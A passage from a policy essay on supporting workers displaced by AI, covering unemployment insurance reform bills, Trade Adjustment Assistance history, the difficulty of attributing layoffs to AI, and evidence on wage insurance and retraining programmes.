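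The ladder of extra weeks suits a recession better than it suits the damage from AI seen so far. In its central case, Goldman Sachs estimates that AI will add 0.6 percentage points to the unemployment rate over ten years. A rise that slow would never meet the half-point trigger, and it would reach the 5.5% step only if unemployment was already close to 5%. Goldman's worst case of 2.4 points would trigger the extra weeks, but in the milder cases a displaced worker would get only the regular 26. The permanent minimum standards would therefore help most people displaced by AI more than the extension to 52 weeks would.

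### The jobseeker's allowance and Transition Wages

The bill would also create a jobseeker's allowance for people regular UI doesn't cover, including gig workers, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). The 2025 version set the allowance at $250 a week for 26 weeks ($6,500 in total), rising with inflation. The National Employment Law Project's *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers* lists self-employed people, carers returning to work, people leaving prison and new graduates among those who would qualify. Claimants would have had to be looking for work and either be at least 19 or have finished high school. Those looking for fewer than 20 hours of work a week would have received at most half the allowance.

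This provision fits the evidence on AI better than anything else in the bill, because it would pay people whom no firm has hired and would do so at any unemployment rate, whereas Anthropic's framework would wait until the rate reached about 10%. But the payment is small, and 26 weeks is short for a young person in a job market like Canada's, where some spells without work now last almost a year. The 2025 bill allowed more weeks when unemployment was high. Once the unemployment rate passed 7.5%, it also allowed self-employed people with documented incomes to receive about 75% of their former earnings.

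The 2026 bill adds Transition Wages, which would give people displaced by technological change an income while they retrain. Blake gives the length as up to 26 additional weeks, but also cites a report in Roll Call, a newspaper that covers Congress, of support lasting up to two years. The two figures are consistent if the 26 weeks follow 26 regular weeks and 52 extended ones, for a total of 104. Retraining often takes longer than a normal claim lasts, and many people now have to choose between finishing a course and paying the rent.

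The 2026 bill adds a pilot scheme for tuition and a section on suitable work, the standard that determines which job offers a claimant may refuse. It also changes how benefits count towards the earned income tax credit, a payment to low-wage workers. Wyden has separately proposed a tax on data centres to help fund support for workers.

Transition Wages require proof that technology caused the job loss, which is hard to establish. The other parts of the bill avoid this problem, and the Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* also argues for a stronger safety net for people who lose a job for any reason.

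### Do longer benefits slow job search?

The main economic objection to unemployment benefits is that people look less hard for work while receiving them, and they do. Ioana Marinescu and Daphné Skandalis (2021) tracked applications on a large French job-search website, comparing each person's behavior over time so that changes in who was still unemployed would not distort the result. In the year before benefits ran out, people's search effort rose by at least 50%, and the wage they aimed for fell by at least 2.4%.

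The effect on time out of work is more modest. Lawrence Katz and Bruce Meyer estimated in 1990 that each extra week of entitlement lengthens the average spell of unemployment by 0.16 to 0.20 weeks. At that rate, raising Florida's limit from 12 weeks to 26 would lengthen the average spell by two or three weeks. An extra 52 weeks would add a more substantial eight to ten weeks, if the relationship held over so long an extension.

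Those figures describe what happens to individuals, but what matters for policy is total employment. If one applicant searches less hard, another may get the job. The Great Recession let economists look for the total effect, because benefits lasted up to 99 weeks in some states and much less in others. The states with longer benefits also had worse job markets, so simply comparing states doesn't show the effect of the benefits.

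Marcus Hagedorn, Fatih Karahan and colleagues compared neighbouring counties across state borders. They concluded that benefit extensions explained most of the lasting rise in unemployment after the Great Recession, chiefly because generous benefits pushed up wages, which led employers to create fewer jobs. Christopher Boone, Arindrajit Dube and colleagues later compared border counties too, but found that the extensions had little or no effect on employment.

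Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, John Coglianese and Loukas Karabarbounis (2019) used errors in state unemployment data to test the effect of extending benefits. The length of benefits depended on early estimates of each state's unemployment rate, which statisticians later revised. Some states had therefore paid benefits for longer because of a data error, not because their economies were worse. The economists compared these states with others and found that the extensions raised unemployment by at most 0.3 percentage points. Their result seems more persuasive because the errors had nothing to do with local hiring.

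During the pandemic, the federal government increased the size of unemployment payments as well as their length. From spring to July 2020 it added $600 a week to every benefit, and about three-quarters of eligible workers could collect more than their old wage. Peter Ganong, Fiona Greig and colleagues studied claimants' bank records and found that the larger payments had large effects on spending and small effects on how quickly people found work. Much of the economy was shut at the time, so the effect on job finding may not be the same in normal conditions.

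Conditions were more normal in June 2021, when about half the states began ending pandemic benefits early. Kyle Coombs, Arindrajit Dube and colleagues found that by early August, the share of affected workers receiving benefits had fallen by 35 percentage points and the share employed had risen by 4.4 points. Roughly one person found a job for every eight who lost benefits, and spending fell. Harry Holzer, Glenn Hubbard and Michael Strain found a much bigger response to the same cuts: the rate at which unemployed people of prime working age moved into jobs rose by about two-thirds. Employers were short of staff that summer, so cutting benefits was more likely to raise employment than it would be when jobs are scarce.

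### When benefits should rise

Camille Landais, Pascal Michaillat and Emmanuel Saez (2018) developed a rule for setting benefits based on how tight or slack the job market is. If 100 people are competing for 60 openings in a slack market and one of them sends twice as many applications, that person's chances improve and everyone else's get slightly worse, but firms still fill only 60 jobs. More searching by everyone would therefore do little to raise employment.

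The standard approach, known as the Baily–Chetty formula after the two economists who developed it, sets the replacement rate by weighing how much the income is worth to people without work against the search it discourages. Landais and colleagues add a correction:

*best replacement rate = Baily–Chetty rate + (effect of benefits on tightness × effect of tightness on welfare)*

Labor market tightness is the number of vacancies relative to the amount of job searching. Raising it improves welfare in a slump, when it is too low, and does harm in a boom, when firms struggle to hire. If higher benefits raise tightness, that effect is a reason to raise benefits in slumps and lower them in booms.

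Unemployment benefits raise labor market tightness, the ratio of vacancies to job search, when people search less and vacancies stay the same. They lower it if they push up wages so far that firms post fewer jobs, as Hagedorn and colleagues believe happened after 2008. Marinescu's 2017 study of CareerBuilder, an American job site, supports the first possibility. It found that a 10% increase in benefit duration cut applications by 1% and had no robust effect on vacancies. With Skandalis and Daniel Zhao, Marinescu also studied the $600 weekly supplement of 2020 using data from Glassdoor, another job site. They found that a 10% rise in benefits cut applications by 3.6% and did not reduce vacancies.

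The argument favours generous benefits for workers displaced by AI if jobs are scarce across the economy. It is much weaker if AI shrinks office work while hospitals and builders cannot find staff, because a long benefit may also delay a change of occupation that the worker will eventually have to make. The argument for Transition Wages is that a claimant could use the time to train for one of the unfilled jobs, but this depends on the training being effective.

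Longer benefits probably do little about the lower pay that follows displacement. Arash Nekoei and Andrea Weber found that nine more weeks of entitlement in Austria raised wages in the next job by about 0.5%. Johannes Schmieder, Till von Wachter and Stefan Bender found that longer entitlement in Germany slightly lowered those wages, because time out of work reduces what employers offer. Both effects are much smaller than the losses of 12% to 25% that long-serving workers suffered in the Pennsylvania and Connecticut studies.

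### Old computers

State agencies have to pay whatever benefit Congress chooses. *Making things better in your state* (Evermore, 2026) reported in November that Americans had filed 203,000 new claims in a week, still close to historic lows. In one week in spring 2020, they filed more than six million. Systems crashed across the country, and Evermore notes that agencies had been short of money for decades. New Jersey's governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a 1959 programming language that the state's system still ran on.

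Those computers also shaped the policy. Congress had wanted to replace each worker's full wage, but many state systems could not do the calculation in time. Legislators settled on a flat $600, which was about enough to bring the average claimant up to their old pay but left most low-paid claimants well above it. This led to many of the later complaints that benefits exceeded wages. The 2025 bill would have raised the replacement rate to 100% in emergencies, and the 2026 bill has its own section on emergency benefits, so states would need computers that can do the wage calculation many could not do in 2020.

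A new claims system can still fail. Florida launched one in 2013 for about $78 million, and it could not handle the volume of claims in 2020. Between 2013 and 2015, an automated system in Michigan wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud. Actual fraud took an estimated $100 billion to $135 billion of pandemic unemployment benefits, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. Careful checks stop more fraud than fast payment does, but they leave honest claimants without money for weeks.

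Congress provided $2 billion in 2021 to improve the systems and took back half of it two years later. Some members of both parties want to try again. Wyden and the Republican senator Mike Crapo have proposed a framework with new requirements for online claims and in-person alternatives. The National Employment Law Project broadly welcomed it in *On the Bipartisan Unemployment Insurance Program Integrity and Improved Administration Framework*. A bill from the Democrat Chris Coons and the Republican Bill Cassidy addresses a smaller problem. According to Senator Coons's office (2025), help with job search often starts only after the agency approves a claim, which can take weeks, and the bill would let states offer it earlier.

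The newest parts of Wyden's bill would be the hardest to run. For regular UI, state agencies can check a claim against wage records that employers file every quarter. Those records contain little or nothing about a freelancer or a new graduate. When Congress opened benefits to the self-employed in 2020, states at first took applicants' word for what they had earned, and fraud in that program was especially bad. Under Transition Wages, the same agencies would also have to judge why a job disappeared.

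## Should extra help go only to people who lose their jobs to AI?

Governments can tie extra help to the cause of a job loss, as Transition Wages would, or give every displaced worker the same help. Aid tied to a cause can be more generous because fewer people get it, and a government can charge the cost to whoever gained from the change that ended the jobs. But someone has to establish the cause before anyone gets paid. The United States tied aid to a cause for 60 years through Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade, and several AI proposals copy it.

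### Sixty years of Trade Adjustment Assistance

In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor pointed out that a government could tax the people who gained from lower tariffs, compensate the people who lost, and leave nobody worse off. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), by the former White House budget official Jacob Leibenluft, traces how this idea became law. The president of the steelworkers' union proposed a version to a presidential commission in 1954, and the commission rejected it by 16 votes to 1. John F. Kennedy took up the idea, which helped him win union support, and as president he made it part of his push to cut tariffs. He argued that people hurt by foreign competition "should not be required to bear the full brunt of the impact".

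Together with unemployment insurance, benefits under the 1962 law could reach up to 75% of a worker's old wage for a year, with 26 more weeks for people in training. But to qualify, workers had to show that imports resulting from a trade agreement were the major cause of their job loss. Over the next six years, groups of workers filed 26 applications, and the government approved none of them. The first approvals came in November 1969.

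Congress loosened the test in 1974 and gave officials 60 days to decide. The government certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. It approved 81% of applications in 1980, but fewer than 15% in 1981 and 1982, after Ronald Reagan's administration took a harder line. The reasons for layoffs cannot have changed that much in a year, so officials had enough room for judgement to reverse most of their decisions. Benjamin Hyman, an economist, found in 2018 that some investigators were also much more likely than others to approve petitions from the same industry.

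In the later form of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a claim had two stages. A group of workers, their union or their employer petitioned the Department of Labor, which investigated whether trade had contributed to the layoffs. If the department certified the group, each member applied to a state agency for benefits. The department's review was long, and applicants got no short-term support from the programme while they waited, according to WITA's *Jackson House Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2024). Some people waited months or years after losing their job before they got any help from TAA.

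Few of the people harmed by imports got that far. Competition from China cost as many as 2 million American jobs in the early to mid 2000s. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. After the cuts of 1981, many workers seem to have believed that the government had abolished the programme, and service workers could not qualify until 2009. Leibenluft thinks coverage was low because officials put more effort into excluding ineligible workers than into reaching eligible ones. The labour economist Ioana Marinescu blames a strict limit that Congress set on funding, but the limit applied to training, not to the weekly payments, so it does not explain why the government certified so few people.

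Unions filed many of the petitions for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), so a similar program for AI could have trouble reaching workers in exposed offices, few of which have a union. The most recent studies of TAA's training and wage insurance suggest that the people who got help fared better than the program's reputation implies.

The programme ended because Congress failed to renew it. Its rules largely reverted to the 2002 version in July 2021, and a year later the Department of Labor stopped certifying petitions. Anyone laid off after 30 June 2022 was ineligible, even if the department had already certified their group, so two colleagues at one plant could lose their jobs a week apart and only one be eligible. In 2021, the last full year, the department certified 801 petitions covering about 107,000 workers, according to the BlueGreen Alliance, a campaign group that wants Congress to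 revive the programme. By September 2023, only 3,110 participants were left (USW, *TAA Termination Impacts*, 2024).

### What Equitable Growth would do differently

Equitable Growth argues that politicians never fully committed to Trade Adjustment Assistance because they wanted it mainly to get trade deals passed. Each renewal became part of a fight about trade. In 1974, Congress created a trust fund meant to grow with imports, but no administration ever put it into operation. A similar fund for AI could grow with displacement and draw on taxes paid by those who profit most from the technology.

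Speed matters nearly as much, because long unemployment does lasting damage to earnings and health. The study proposes a maximum number of days between a layoff and a decision. Help could start even earlier, since federal law already requires many employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. Workers in certain high-risk occupations could qualify automatically when they lose their jobs.

The study also recommends giving workers more say. In the 1960s the meatpacking company Armour had an "automation fund" that came out of union bargaining. Labour, management and outside experts jointly ran such funds, and those running Armour's adjusted its mix of relocation help and retraining as they learned what worked. Simply giving people large training vouchers would be riskier, given the poor record of for-profit colleges. The remaining recommendations are to pay people while they train, choose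 courses that lead to actual vacancies, collect better data on where jobs are disappearing, and help hard-hit places even if AI's effects are more scattered than those of imports.

### Did AI cause the layoff?

Suppose a call centre starts the year with 400 staff. In January it installs an AI system that answers routine calls, and lays off the 100 people it no longer needs. In June it loses a client that supplied 40% of its calls, and lays off 120 more. In October it moves a third of the remaining work to the Philippines and lays off another 60, leaving 120 staff.

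Counting the losses in the order they happened attributes 100 of the 280 lost jobs to AI. But without the AI system, the other two changes would have left 160 jobs instead of 120, so by that measure AI accounts for only 40. Treating each cause as if it had happened alone attributes 100 lost jobs to AI, 160 to the client and 133 to the move, which add up to 393, more than the centre lost. All of these calculations are correct, so a law covering layoffs "due to AI" would have to specify which one to use.

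Even then, nothing would show which 40 of the 280 people had lost their jobs to AI. The causes may also be connected. The client may have left because it bought its own AI system, and AI tools may have made it easier to hand the work to less experienced staff abroad.

In Empiricrafting's podcast interview *Ioana Marinescu on insuring workers*, Marinescu suggests a rough test in which an agency could treat a layoff as due to AI if the worker's occupation is highly exposed to AI and the employer has recently invested in it. She expects mistakes in both directions and says she has not fully worked out the process. All 280 people at the call centre would qualify, but a translator would not if she worked for a small agency that uses no AI and was laid off because the agency's main client now uses it.

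The investment part of the test will also exclude fewer people as AI spreads. Once nearly every employer has bought AI, only the occupation part will still exclude many people.

### What employers would report

Another option is to use the reasons employers give for layoffs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a company that helps laid-off workers find jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and their stated reasons. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) counts 75,321 announced cuts in November. Employers blamed AI for 20,992 of them, more than 16 times as many as in October. AI's ability to replace workers cannot have grown that much in a month, so the monthly figure mostly reflects which companies made announcements and how they explained them.

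From January to November, employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI, about 21% of all the cuts they announced. But announced cuts are a small part of all layoffs. American employers normally lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people a month, so even if every attribution were right, AI would account for less than 1% of layoffs.

Companies have reasons to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. Shareholders would rather hear about automation than about a lost client. One of Marinescu's interviewers gave the example of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, which blamed AI for layoffs when, a cynic might say, its share price was falling and its industry was struggling. If blaming AI also got departing staff an extra year of public benefits, at no cost to the company, more companies would do it.

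Employers sometimes have reasons not to disclose AI layoffs, because customers, unions and politicians may object. In March 2025 New York added a question about automation to its mass-layoff notice form, and in the first few months no company ticked the box. Companies would have another reason not to report AI layoffs if doing so raised their contributions to a fund for displaced workers.

The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), a bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Mark Warner, would make reporting compulsory for listed companies and federal agencies. The Labor Department would decide which private companies to add. Every quarter, each employer would have to report four numbers:

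- people laid off because AI replaced or automated their work
- people hired because of AI
- posts that someone held in the previous quarter and that the employer has decided not to fill because of AI
- people the employer is retraining because of AI

In each case the change must be "substantially due" to AI, a phrase the bill does not define. The bill also does not provide for audits or penalties. The call centre could defend almost any number from 0 to 280, and if it were privately owned it might not have to report at all.

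The count of unfilled posts is the most useful of the four, because most of the harm so far has come through reduced hiring. It would still miss some of that harm, since a company that hired fewer graduates without leaving an existing post empty might have nothing to report.

These numbers could be useful as national statistics, because the trend would still be informative if companies misreported in much the same way every quarter. The numbers would be much less useful for deciding who gets benefits, because companies would change their answers once money depended on them.

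Senator Mark Warner and the Republican Ted Budd have since proposed a voluntary alternative, the Workforce Transparency Act. According to *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI’s Impact, Guide Lawmakers* (2026), from Warner's office, companies could submit anonymised data on which tasks people use AI for, and where. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the bill. The data would help economists work out which occupations are exposed to AI, but not why a particular company cut staff.

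### Marinescu's two programmes

Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, accepts an imperfect test of whether AI caused a job loss and adds a second programme that needs no test. Her AI Adjustment Insurance would follow the TAA model, giving workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. Her Digital Dividend would pay everyone a small amount of cash, funded by a tax on the digital sector. If AI mostly forces people to change jobs, the insurance would provide most of the support. If it destroys jobs for good, the government would raise the tax and the dividend until people could rely on the payments. Marinescu sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board.

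In the Empiricrafting interview, Marinescu favours a sales tax on all digital companies, since a tax on AI alone would be easier to avoid. The government would invest the revenue and pay the dividend from the returns. The tax might also slow the spread of AI a little, which she sees as an advantage because it would give workers more time to move. She wants Congress to set up both programmes now, because legislation is slow and people may be more willing to share the gains before they know whether they will be among the winners.

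The dividend would be tiny at first. Paying $100 a year to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $34 billion, and a fund earning 4% would need $850 billion to cover it. In the early years, the dividend would mainly be useful for setting up a payment system that the government could use if it needed to send larger sums. A translator who did not qualify for AI-specific help would get regular unemployment insurance and about $2 a week from the dividend.

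### Tests that ignore the cause

A government can also direct extra help to people who are likely to need it, regardless of why they lost their jobs. The European Union set up its Globalisation Adjustment Fund in 2006 for workers who lost jobs to changes in trade, but since 2021 the fund has covered large restructurings of any kind, generally those with at least 200 redundancies.

A mass-layoff test is quick and, as in the Pennsylvania study, does not require judging why each person was let go. But the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which wants the EU to set aside money for AI-driven adjustment, thinks AI is unlikely to cause sudden mass redundancies. Employers could also stay below the threshold by spreading out their cuts.

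An agency could instead publish a list of shrinking occupations and help anyone laid off from one of them, but it might list the wrong ones. About a decade ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that nobody should train as a radiologist any more, yet radiology jobs are now more popular than ever, according to The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI*. A list based on jobs already lost would avoid that mistake, but it would come late.

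A large loss of earnings is the most direct test of who should get extra help, because the help is meant to offset that loss. States could identify most of these losses from wage records they already hold. But a loss takes months to appear, so help based on this test could only supplement unemployment benefits. The largest payments could also go to people who used to earn the most.

The table compares how the tests apply to four people. It assumes that call-centre agents and translators are on the list of shrinking occupations, and that each laid-off worker's next job pays a quarter less than the one they lost.

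| Worker | AI test (exposed occupation, AI investment) | Mass layoff | Shrinking occupation | Large earnings loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call-centre agent laid off after the client leaves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Translator laid off by a small agency that uses no AI | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cleaner laid off when a large hotel closes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Graduate whom nobody has hired | No | No | No | No |

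### Who is owed more?

The moral case for special treatment is that governments could have restrained AI and chose not to. If the public expects to gain from that choice, it owes something to the people harmed by it. Seth Benzell, one of Marinescu's interviewers, objected that cutting a tariff is a government action, whereas AI would arrive even if the government did nothing. On that view, a ban on AI would be the policy, and the people harmed by the ban should be compensated. Marinescu answered that letting AI spread is also a collective decision, whichever option is treated as the default.

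Some supporters of a separate scheme also want the companies that benefit from AI to pay for it. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) proposes a fund to which heavy users of AI would contribute more, but concedes that this could discourage smaller businesses from using AI. A government could also tax AI and spend the money on every displaced worker, so this argument is more about funding than about who should qualify.

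On the other side, the hotel cleaner on $500 a week has lost as large a share of her income as the office worker on $85,000, and she has less to fall back on. Equitable Growth calls it perverse to give much more help to someone who loses a well-paid job to AI than to a low-wage worker laid off for another reason. In 1973, Richard Nixon proposed phasing out TAA in favour of better unemployment benefits for everybody. The Argument takes the same position today: "We don’t need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders."

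Another argument for targeted help is political. The political scientist Yotam Margalit found that in the 2004 election, voters punished the governing party more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses, especially where the government had rejected more TAA applications. Help may therefore reduce a backlash, but a programme that promises help and then refuses most applicants could make it worse.

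Equitable Growth proposes raising the minimum support for all displaced workers and treating any help tied to AI as a supplement. That seems right, and the case for it gets stronger as AI displaces more workers. While AI causes few layoffs, limiting the extra help to people who lost their jobs to AI saves a lot of money, but hardly anyone gets the help. If AI displaced millions, most claimants would probably qualify, and the main effect of checking why they lost their jobs would be to make them wait.

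## Do wage insurance and retraining get displaced workers into good jobs?

Unemployment benefits stop when a worker takes a new job, but the pay cut that often comes with it can last for years. Wage insurance temporarily covers part of that loss. Retraining is meant to avoid the loss by qualifying the worker for a better job.

On the evidence so far, wage insurance gets people back to work sooner, but not into better jobs than they would have found anyway. Some training does lead to better jobs, but the strongest results come from small programmes that choose their students carefully. Most of those students had been in low-paid work, so we can learn little from these results about how well training would work for a laid-off insurance underwriter in mid-career.

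### How wage insurance works

The main American wage insurance scheme was part of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). From 2009, a worker aged 50 or over who lost a job to foreign trade and took a lower-paid one could collect half the difference between the two wages for up to two years. Younger workers had to enrol in training to keep their extended unemployment benefits, but people on wage insurance did not.

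A worker whose pay fell from $60,000 to $44,000 would have received half the loss, or $8,000 a year, bringing their income to $52,000. But Congress capped payments at $10,000 over two years, so the money would have run out three months into the second year. Congress also excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000. The table applies these rules to four workers who find a new job quickly.

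| Old salary | New salary | Half the gap, per year | TAA payment over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $26,000 | $19,500 | $3,250 | $6,500 |
| $50,000 | $40,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| $60,000 | $44,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 (capped) |
| $85,000 | $63,750 | $10,625 | Nothing (new salary too high) |

These limits suited factory workers. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) report in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* that 85% of recipients never reached the cap and the average recipient collected about $5,600. An office worker whose pay falls from $85,000 to $63,750 loses more money than anyone else in the table but would get nothing. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI pay well, so a scheme for workers displaced by AI would exclude many of them unless its limits were higher.

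The two-year payment period started when the worker began a new job or when regular unemployment insurance ran out, whichever came first. Someone who took a year to find work would therefore usually have had about 18 months of payments left, which gave workers another reason to find a job quickly.

If wage insurance replaces half of lost wages, a $30,000 job is worth $40,000 a year to someone who used to earn $50,000, while the payments last (ignoring the cap). In theory, job seekers will therefore accept lower offers and search harder, because any offer they get is worth more. They may settle for a bad job and be stuck in it when the payments end. But employers tend to offer less to people who have been out of work for a long time, so starting sooner could mean better starting pay. It's unclear from theory alone which effect is bigger.

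Private insurers do not sell wage insurance. Hyman and colleagues suggest one likely reason: the people who expected to lose their jobs would be the first to buy it.

### What the TAA scheme did

Hyman and colleagues used the age limit to measure the effect of wage insurance. They followed 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms that had petitioned for TAA, through payroll records from 2007 to 2014. A worker laid off at 51 could get wage insurance and one laid off at 47 generally could not, but the two were otherwise much alike, so the researchers looked for a jump in employment at age 50.

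Disability insurance complicates this because its rules become easier to meet at age 50, and some people then stop working. To remove that effect, the researchers measured the jump at age 50 among workers whose firms' petitions the government had rejected, and subtracted it. Those workers could not get wage insurance, so any jump among them had another cause.

In the first two years after the layoff, eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job than workers slightly too young to qualify. The difference faded to zero after four years. Over those four years, eligible workers earned about $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, a gain of 26% over the younger group's average of $68,630.

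Almost all of the gain came from going back to work about three months sooner. Eligible workers' first jobs paid no less than ineligible workers' but were no better, and the firms that hired them were of similar size and age. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that wage insurance helped people move from shrinking industries to growing ones, which some economists had hoped it would do. That may be because people over 50 have few working years left to benefit from such a move, so younger workers might respond differently.

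An earlier, smaller study of Virginia by Hyman, Kovak and colleagues found less encouraging results for pay. Eligible workers later earned the same as or slightly less than people who did not qualify, and the early employment gain faded there too.

The scheme seems to have paid for itself. Payments and administration cost about $3,100 per eligible worker, counting the many who never claimed. The government got back about $10,800 per eligible worker, slightly more than half from lower unemployment benefits and the rest from tax on the extra earnings. The extra tax alone would have covered the cost. A scheme open to everyone would save less on benefits. TAA workers could draw unemployment benefits for years, so every month of earlier work saved money. Ordinary benefits usually stop after 26 weeks, so the government saves nothing on them when someone finds a job in month nine instead of month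 twelve.

Another weakness of the comparison is that the younger workers had to train to get extended benefits, so some of them may have been out of work because they were in class. When Hyman and colleagues simulated responses to the subsidy without any role for training, time without work fell by about half a quarter, compared with about a full quarter in the data. Both figures are within the margin of error, but the training rule could explain some of the difference.

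### Would it work for everyone?

Fewer than 0.3% of people filing new unemployment claims could get wage insurance through Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), and employers did not know which applicants had it. *Wage Insurance* (2024), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, warns that a larger scheme might lead employers to offer lower wages, knowing that some applicants would get a top-up. Part of the subsidy would then go to firms.

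A national scheme might also help some job seekers at the expense of others. In a study published in 2013, Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested for this in France by varying the share of educated young job seekers in each area who got intensive job-search support. Those who got it were more likely to find stable work, but partly because they took jobs that others would have had, especially where jobs were scarce. Wage insurance could have the same effect. Hyman and colleagues found that its effects were no weaker in places with high unemployment, which is somewhat reassuring, but so few people were eligible that any effect on other job seekers would be hard to see.

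### Canada and Germany

Canada tested wage insurance in the 1990s with the Earnings Supplement Project, which offered randomly chosen displaced workers 75% of the gap between their old and new pay for two years if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. The supplement was more generous than TAA's. Statistics Canada surveyed about 8,500 people in five cities 15 months after they enrolled. According to SRDC's *Lessons Learned from the Earnings Supplement Project*, the offer raised full-time employment by 4.4 percentage points, but earnings were 4.6% lower at 15 months. It had almost no effect on the benefits people drew.

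SRDC, the research organisation behind that account, also held focus groups halfway through the 26 weeks. Most participants were anxious to get back to work and liked the offer, but by then they had concluded the job market was tough. In a later survey, most people who had not used the supplement said they could not find a suitable full-time job in time.

Germany's wage insurance scheme covered workers aged 50 or over and paid 50% of the gap between their old and new pay in the first year and 30% in the second. Workers had to apply before starting the new job. When researchers told some job seekers about the scheme, awareness rose but few additional people signed up, so the estimates of the scheme's effect on employment are too imprecise to be much use.

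The American scheme set no deadline for finding work and did not require workers to apply first. More than 40% of the eligible workers who found new jobs took longer than 26 weeks, so Canada's 26-week deadline would have excluded them. TAA's pilot had the same deadline before 2009, and few people used the pilot. Another Canadian programme, the Self-Sufficiency Project, subsidised people leaving welfare and gave them a year to find full-time work. Its results were much like TAA's, and it also paid for itself.

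The deadline probably explains much of the disappointing Canadian result. It doesn't explain the lower earnings, which we would expect if a more generous subsidy led some people to accept worse jobs. A national scheme that paid 75% of the earnings gap might therefore do less to raise pay than one that paid 50%.

### Litan's transition insurance

Robert Litan, an economist at Brookings, has promoted wage insurance since the 1980s, usually with a formula close to TAA's but covering many more workers. In 2005 he, Lael Brainard and Nicholas Warren estimated that a national scheme would cost roughly $25 a year per American worker. In *Wage insurance* (2016), Litan presented it as a policy that both parties could support. Barack Obama proposed a version that year, but Congress did not pass it.

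In October 2026 Litan proposed "transition insurance" and estimated its cost in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. The cost of such a scheme depends mainly on how many people take worse jobs and on the scheme's limits. If AI displaced 6% to 7% of American workers over ten years, as Goldman Sachs estimates, about a million people a year would lose their jobs. If they all found worse-paid work and collected $5,600 each, as the average TAA recipient did, the scheme would cost $5.6 billion a year, or about $35 per American worker. If they were all like the $85,000 office worker and the scheme had no limits, it would cost about $21 billion a year, or $130 per worker. Both figures are before any savings on benefits or extra tax revenue.

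Even the higher figure is small for a national programme, but it is based on the assumption that a million people a year find new work. Wage insurance pays nothing to people who can't find work, or to graduates looking for a first job, who have no previous wage to insure.

### What ordinary training programmes achieved

Third Way, a centrist Washington think tank, proposes both federal wage insurance and better training in its *AI Disruption Plan*, arguing that retraining alone may not replace lost income. Governments have usually relied on training. According to Mowat Centre's *The effectiveness of training*, a Canadian review, they try to give people new skills because unemployment benefits do nothing about earnings losses that last for years.

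The best early test covered the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), the main American programme for poor adults and young people from 1983. In the late 1980s, researchers randomly assigned about 20,000 applicants in 16 areas to get its services or be turned away. Howard Bloom and colleagues reported in 1997 that women offered the services earned about $1,200 (10%) more over 30 months and men about $1,000 (5%), while young people gained nothing. The General Accounting Office found that after five years the gains for adults were no longer statistically significant.

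The Workforce Investment Act (WIA) replaced JTPA, and WIA's successor is still the main federal training law. The government tested WIA with another experiment, which began in 2011 and covered 28 areas. Some job seekers got only basic services such as job listings. Others also got one-to-one help from a counsellor, and a third group could get money for training too. After 30 months, counselling, which is much cheaper than training, had raised earnings, but access to training money had no detectable additional effect. However, 30 months is a short time to judge a long course, and many people in the other groups had found training elsewhere.

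WIA had a separate stream for displaced workers, and its results were weak. Carolyn Heinrich, Peter Mueser and colleagues compared people who entered it with similar job seekers in 12 states. The participants earned less at first because they were in class instead of at work. They later caught up and sometimes moved ahead, but they gained less than the low-income adults in the other stream.

The gains from retraining also depend on what people study. A 2005 study by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed displaced workers in Washington State who went to community college. It found that a year of courses raised long-term earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women. Technical, maths and science courses raised them by 14% and 29%, while other courses had little effect.

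### Did TAA's training work?

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about training under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). For a 2012 government evaluation, the research firm Mathematica matched participants with similar people who had claimed unemployment benefits. Over four years, the participants earned less in total than the comparison group. Mathematica estimated the net cost to society at about $54,000 per participant.

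Hyman's 2018 study used the fact that some Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) investigators approved far more petitions than others. Workers whose cases went to lenient investigators were more likely to get help for reasons unrelated to the workers themselves, so comparing them with workers who had stricter investigators is fairer than matching recipients with similar non-recipients. Hyman estimated that people who trained gave up about $10,000 in earnings during training but were about $50,000 ahead after ten years. Hyman and colleagues put the benefit to workers at $2.70 for each dollar of net public cost, compared with 40 cents to $1 for most unemployment insurance.

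Much of the disagreement comes from how long each study followed workers. Mathematica's study stopped four years after the layoff, when some trainees had not been working for long, so it counted most of the cost and only part of the benefit. But the yearly gain in Hyman's study shrank and was gone by the tenth year. The courses may have taught skills that lost their value as jobs changed, or other workers may have caught up by gaining experience. Hyman's data don't settle which. The answer matters for AI because skills would go out of date faster if AI made jobs change faster.

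### Programmes built around particular employers

Sectoral programmes train people for particular jobs in industries that are hiring, and work closely with the employers there. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021) reviewed several randomised trials of these programmes and found that earnings rose by 12% to 34% after training and that the gains lasted.

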